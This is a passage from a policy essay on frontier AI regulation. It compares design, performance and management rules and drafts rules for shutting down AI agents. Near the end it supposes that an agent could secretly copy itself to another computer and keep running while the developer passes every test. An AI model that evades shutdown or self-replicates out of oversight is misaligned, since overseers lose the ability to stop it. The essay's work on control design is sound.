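A developer breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but not if the framework is weak, so the law can reward vague commitments. A company that promises to stop training when a model reaches a certain score could pay up to $1 million if it continues. A company that promises to "take appropriate measures" faces much less risk of a penalty. No California agency approves these frameworks. Medical device makers also draft the tests in their change control plans, but FDA has to approve those tests before anyone relies on them.

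Defenders of these laws can reply that nobody but the developers knows enough to write the standard. Hadfield points out that the companies keep most of the knowledge about frontier models as trade secrets, and that outsiders can't buy a model and take it apart as they could a car. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities but did not specify which tests to run. Detailed government requirements written under those conditions would probably have been bad.

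Publishing the frameworks also lets outsiders compare them, and a company that lies about following its own can be fined. Some developers have gone further. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting staff from four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work on its premises to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Outside assessment makes it harder for the company to fool itself, but the arrangement is voluntary and no law would stop OpenAI from ending it.

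These replies justify asking developers to draft the standard, but they don't explain why nobody should be able to reject the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this distinction in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes two separate checks. The first is whether a developer follows its framework, and the second is whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Only the government could decide the second. Government examiners would carry out both checks at first, partly on the model of the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Accredited private firms might later take over some of the first check.

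The regulator would review the minimum standards regularly, using the best practice of any developer as evidence of what is possible. ARI would never let the level of safety fall from one review to the next, although the regulator could change the technical requirements. That should prevent companies from abandoning their promises when competition gets tougher. But before replacing a requirement, the regulator would have to show that the new one is at least as safe. NHTSA has the same equivalence problem with exemptions, and it would be harder to solve for AI because the measurements are worse.

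Hadfield would bring in private regulators from the start. The government would set outcomes and license several competing firms to turn those outcomes into technical requirements. Each developer would have to sign up with one of the firms. One outcome might be that a model does not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. A firm whose methods failed to achieve the outcome would lose its licence and all its customers. Hadfield, who developed the idea with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argues that this system would attract investment into better ways of testing AI, which governments are unlikely to fund on the same scale.

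Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient firm. Hadfield answers that the threat of losing a licence limits how lenient a firm can be, and that competitors would report one another. This could work for accident rates or bias in hiring, where the government can measure results within a year or two. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, because a strict firm and a lax one would both have perfect records until the disaster. The government would then have to judge the firms' methods, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

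*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that earned a private certificate would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but it removes the threat of liability, one of the few outcome rules they face now, in exchange for a certificate that may turn out to be worth little. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination.

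California has begun to create a market for such checks. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" starting on 1 January 2027, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator McNerney. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI supported both bills and has called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities.

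Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give the government more power than either state does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is a design rule that an inspector could enforce by checking dates, and it would give evaluators time to find problems. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford the compliance costs more easily than a new competitor could. But the power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, and it would address the complaint about self-written standards more directly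 than another published framework would.

### Review before release

The US government already reviews some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that the government did not intend to require licences. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria", and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to disclose information about the framework.

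NHTSA could not regulate cars this way, because the Safety Act requires the agency's standards to be objective. A carmaker can read the standard, run the test and know before it builds a factory whether its car is legal. An AI developer can spend heavily on a model without knowing what the government will test or what result would count as a failure. The public also cannot tell whether officials stopped a release because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

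Governments have reasons for some secrecy. A developer could train its model on published test questions, and a detailed description of officials' concerns might help someone build a weapon. The risks may also change faster than an agency can write standards, so a government that could act only on published tests might be unable to stop a dangerous release. These reasons support keeping the test questions secret and having an emergency power, but not hiding which risks the government considers, how it reaches a decision or how a company can appeal.

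ARI's proposal would keep an emergency power but limit it. Only senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to halt work or withdraw a model, and a court could uphold the order only if they had substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under those rules, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Anthropic's models off the market until July.

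## Writing a rule that can survive technical change

A building code can combine a performance rule with a design rule by requiring doors to last an hour in a furnace and listing 45 millimetres of oak as one way to comply. It can also accept something other than a door, such as a curtain of water, if there is proof that it protects people just as well. The code could let the oak entry lapse after ten years unless somebody renews it, and let an approved manufacturer change a door's hinges without a new test. It could also state that the door is there to give people time to escape. Most working rules mix design and performance requirements in similar ways, so how long a rule lasts depends largely on how its drafters combine them.

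### Listing methods that count as compliance

Small builders can use a list of accepted methods, like a code of practice, to see exactly what will satisfy the rule. Because most builders follow the list, an outdated assumption in it can do as much damage as one in the rule itself.

England's Building Regulations set broad requirements, for example that external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. Official guidance called Approved Documents describes ways to meet them. In 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread through the building's outer cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry concluded that new materials and the practice of adding cladding to old buildings had made it questionable to assume that walls and floors would keep a fire where it started. Fire-safety guidance had relied on that assumption, much as the windshield standard relied on there being a human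 driver.

The inquiry also wanted every section of the guidance to warn that following it does not necessarily satisfy the law. This warning is honest, but it removes some of the certainty that makes a list useful. According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), officials have updated the fire guidance several times since 2017 and began consulting on further changes in March 2026. Their broader review of how to write and update such guidance was still under way almost nine years after the fire.

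### The 2017 rules for small aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to sort planes with up to 19 passengers largely by weight and engine type, because heavier planes were generally faster and more complicated. Manufacturers then began building light, high-performance planes. The FAA added stricter requirements for them, and simple planes had to meet some of those requirements too. New designs often needed an exemption, a finding of equivalent safety, or a "special condition", a requirement the FAA writes for one product. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) reports the prevailing view in the industry that a company could reduce its business risk only by avoiding novel designs.

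In 2013 Congress ordered FAA to rewrite its rules for small planes, and the new rules took effect in August 2017. FAA replaced 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments and equipment with one, which generally requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and to show clearly what they are for. The applicant has to show that its plane meets each rule by a method that FAA accepts. ASTM International, a standards organisation, writes many of these methods in a committee of regulators, manufacturers and other experts. Applicants can also propose their own methods or use the old design rules, so a company with a conventional plane did not have to find a new way to show compliance.

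The first three years went badly, according to GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors. FAA accepted a first set of ASTM methods in May 2018, then neither accepted nor rejected any more until September 2020, while ASTM published four updates. One reason was that FAA had reassigned the person coordinating the reviews. An applicant with its own method waited two years for full approval. Staff were unsure how much detail to ask for, and one applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as under the old rules. By July 2020, FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing planes under the new rules, but no new designs.

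FAA has since published a table that links the methods to the rules, and a guide for its staff. GAO reports that by March 2025 approval times had fallen and FAA had issued no exemptions or special conditions for planes under the new rules. Approvals were slow at first, so the drop does not show that they are now faster than under the old rules. The lack of exemptions also proves little, because a company will seldom need one from a rule that requires only clear markings; any argument about a new design moves to FAA's review of the method. Too few of these planes are flying to compare their safety with that of older ones.

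Even in FAA's own forecast, most of the benefits came from new requirements on stalls and icing, not from flexibility. FAA predicted $17.9 million in safety benefits from these requirements and $9.9 million in savings, at a cost of $3.9 million. It could have added the same requirements to the old rules.

Design rules also still apply to small aircraft. FAA's *Part 23 Amdt 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* describes a "detailed design standard", a set of prescriptive standards for each aircraft. The general list of accepted methods is least useful for the newest products. FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) states that the methods are for traditional planes, "not for novel designs", and leaves the criteria for electric propulsion to an FAA division.

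GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) found that by March 2026 FAA had not certified any crewed electric aircraft for commercial use. The technology is new and manufacturers have had their own delays, but the rewrite also left the separate engine standards largely unchanged. FAA has written special conditions for four electric engines. It required one manufacturer, Safran, to protect high-voltage wiring against electrical discharges that could start a fire.

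### Equivalence, expiry and advance approval

An equivalence clause lets a company depart from a requirement if it proves that its alternative is as safe. This suits the occasional unusual product, but it worked poorly for small aircraft because so many new designs needed it. With NHTSA's exemptions for driverless vehicles, it was also hard to decide what the product had to be as safe as. Drafters can settle that in the clause by naming the hazard and how to measure it. A regulator should also count how often companies use the clause. If several manufacturers in a row need the same finding, the regulator should write that finding into the rule.

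The FAA plans to update its engine standards. A 2024 law gave it a deadline of May 2027, which is a kind of review date. But the Department of Transportation ended the memberships of the relevant advisory committee in August 2025, and by March 2026 the FAA had not yet given the committee the task. A review date is easy to miss, and it only requires somebody to reconsider a rule.

An expiry date is harder to ignore because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. NHTSA's permission for rectangular headlamps in the 1970s had an expiry date, but the defrosting standard has none and still cites test procedures from the 1960s. However, a busy agency or a deadlocked legislature may let a useful protection lapse. Drafters can reduce this risk by attaching the expiry date only to the part of the rule that goes out of date fastest. For example, a law could impose a permanent duty on frontier AI developers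 but make its compute threshold lapse after two years. If the threshold lapsed, the duty would cover every developer above a certain level of spending until the regulator set a new one. Small developers would then have a reason to press for the review.

A rule that cites an outside standard must also specify the edition. Citing "the latest edition" keeps the rule current but lets a private committee change the law. FAA accepts one edition at a time. It accepted ASTM's 2024 edition in May 2025 (*Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards*, 2025) and the 2025 edition in November 2026. Its list of accepted standards is therefore always somewhat behind, but FAA has reviewed everything on it.

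Advance approval works for changes that a company can describe beforehand, as in change control plans for medical devices. An AI regulator could similarly give a company advance approval to add data centres of a known type.

### Stating what a device is for

FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the brakes without explaining why, presumably because the reason seemed obvious. But the reason affects what should replace the pedal in a driverless car. If the pedal is there only to carry out the driver's decision to brake, passengers don't need a replacement they can reach. If it is also there so that anyone in the car can stop it, they need a stop button. Later readers would know which was meant if the standard had included a sentence of purpose beside the requirement.

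The FAA judges a method of complying with a rule by whether it achieves the rule's "safety intent". Some FAA staff and companies told GAO that they still check new methods against the old design rules, in case a method misses an important technical detail. The old rules are a useful record of hazards that engineers identified, but readers have to infer each hazard from the requirement meant to address it. Drafters could note the accident or failure that prompted each design requirement.

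A purpose clause will omit uses that its drafters never thought of, and probably no one in the 1960s pictured a firefighter trying to move a robotaxi. Companies can also use the clause as an excuse, as Zoox did when it argued that its vehicle did not need a foot control. To prevent this, drafters can let the regulator rely on the purpose when it approves an alternative, but bar companies from using it as an excuse.

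### Conditions that favour each kind of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that a performance rule is practical when the government can cheaply measure results, or something closely related to them. A design rule is practical when companies are similar and their technology is stable, because a regulator can then find one good method and require it. The case for a management rule is strongest when neither condition holds.

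These conditions leave out how bad a single failure would be, which matters a great deal for reactors and perhaps for frontier AI. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, also urges regulators to consider carefully how they would enforce each alternative. The table combines these considerations.

| Kind of rule | Must the regulator be able to measure results before harm occurs? | Products it suits | How bad can one failure be? | What the regulator checks |
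| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | No | Similar products that change slowly | Very bad, if a known device prevents it | Whether the device is there and works |
| Performance | Yes | Varied products that one test fits | Very bad, if the test would reveal rare failures | The test result |
| Management | No | Varied products that change quickly | Moderate, unless other rules back it up | Whether the plan is good and the company follows it |
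| Outcome | No | Varied products that change quickly | No worse than the company can pay for | What harm occurred and who caused it |

A management rule can leave the regulator with very little to check. Massachusetts law, as Coglianese and Lazer described it in 2003, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans or make them public. Under stronger federal food safety rules, companies chose their own limits for each critical step in production, but inspectors could read the records and take samples.

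For frontier AI, the first two conditions favour management rules, but the harm a single failure could cause is a reason to require a mechanism wherever a suitable one exists. The most obvious candidate is the ability to shut a system down.

### Three drafts of a shutdown rule

The drafts below are invented examples, not text from any law or bill. They apply to AI agents, meaning systems that act by themselves, for example by running programs, sending messages or operating machinery.

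| Kind of rule | Draft |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Every data centre that runs an agent must have a switch that cuts the agent's computers off from power and outside networks. |
| Performance | Every copy of the agent must stop acting within 60 seconds of an order. An inspector will test this twice a year without warning. |
| Management | The developer must identify when it might need to stop the agent, plan how to do so, rehearse the plan and correct any faults. |

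All three would probably work for an agent that runs in one data centre and only answers questions. The performance draft has a gap for an agent that does more. If the agent has scheduled a payment for tomorrow or started a program on another company's computer, stopping the agent would not stop either one. The rule should therefore cover anything the agent has started or scheduled.

Now the developer spreads the agent over 12 data centres. Each has its own switch, so the developer still complies with the design rule. But large online services usually move work to other sites when one fails, so pressing one switch might only move the agent. To stop it, somebody would have to press all 12 at nearly the same moment.

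The performance rule still works because it covers every copy, wherever it runs, but it is harder to meet because a data centre that has lost its connection would not receive the order. The developer could give each copy permission to run for 40 seconds at a time and renew it every 20 seconds. A copy that lost contact would then stop within 40 seconds, inside the limit. The inspector's test should include cutting off one site, since a test with every connection working would not show whether disconnected copies stop in time. Under the management rule, the developer would need to revise its plan when it opened the second data centre. If it carelessly kept rehearsing only at the first, the regulator would have to notice the lapse.

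Next, customers start to run copies on their own computers. Even if the design rule applied to customers, nobody could press all their switches. The developer could meet the performance rule only by keeping some control over every copy, such as permissions that expire. That would exclude copies that work offline, which a remote mine might need. Lawmakers could limit the duty to copies under the developer's control, as California's vetoed bill did. They could also split it, giving the developer 30 seconds to pass on the order and the customer another 30 to carry it out.

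None of these versions would affect copies of a model whose weights are public, so lawmakers who thought such copies too dangerous would have to restrict publication of the weights. Under the management rule, the developer could truthfully write in its plan that it could not stop such copies. That would be useful to know, but the draft gives nobody the power to reject the plan.

Finally, a customer puts an agent in charge of a crane or the cooling system of a chemical reactor. Cutting the power while the reactor is hot would comply with the design rule but might cause an explosion. The performance draft has the same fault. Expiring permissions would make the problem worse, because an ordinary network failure would also stop the cooling.

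In these cases, the agent has to give up control without simply stopping the equipment. A trained person or a simple separate controller could take over within 60 seconds and then bring the equipment to a safe state. A crane might need two minutes to lower its load, and a reactor might need several hours to cool. No single time limit for reaching a safe state fits both, so the operator would have to propose one for each machine and justify it to the regulator. This adds a management rule. The inspector could not safely hold a surprise drill at a working reactor, and would have to use a simulator or wait for planned maintenance.

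A combined draft could deal with most of these problems:

- The purpose of this rule is to let people stop an agent from doing harm, without causing worse harm by stopping it.
- Within 60 seconds of an order, the agent and anything it has set in motion must lose control of all outside systems. Equipment must then reach a safe state within a time that the regulator has approved.
- The regulator will keep a list of accepted methods, such as expiring permissions. Each entry lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it.
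- A developer may use another method that passes the same tests, including one with part of the network cut off.
- A developer may add data centres of an approved type without a new application, if the agent passes a test before it starts work there.
- Anyone who runs a copy must rehearse a plan that names who can give the order. The regulator may reject the plan.

The 60 seconds and two years are placeholders. A more serious weakness is that an inspector can test only known copies. If an agent had secretly copied itself to somebody else's computer, the developer could pass every test while that copy kept running.

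### Who keeps the list current

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that AI standards should generally come from flexible processes with many kinds of participants, and will probably differ between industries. Different companies often supply the data, train the model, adapt it and put it to use, so Yoo wants standards to make clear who is responsible for what. A shutdown rule for copies that customers run would need to do the same. Writing it would also benefit from participants outside AI, since crane operators and chemical engineers know things about safe states that AI developers do not.

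Yoo is mainly interested in helping companies use AI productively, and would judge its risks against those of real alternatives rather than zero risk. That comparison is sensible for an agent that replaces a fallible clerk, but less helpful for a catastrophe that has no everyday counterpart. AI companies would bring much of the expertise to any committee, but they would also have an interest in cheap methods, so somebody else should make the final decision.

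For small aircraft, ASTM's committee drafts the methods and the FAA decides whether to accept them, which is a workable division of labour. In its November 2026 list, the FAA rejected dozens of ASTM's tables showing which requirements apply to which planes, and changed "should" to "must" throughout one standard. It also refused to count descent arrest systems, such as a parachute for the whole plane, as a way to comply with the rule on stalls.

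An AI regulator would need enough specialists to make such decisions quickly, because a list that went unchanged for as long as the FAA's did would fall several models behind. A law could fund the reviewers and give them 90 days to accept, amend or reject each proposed method. If they missed the deadline, the method should stay off the list, because automatic acceptance could reward companies for overwhelming the regulator with proposals.
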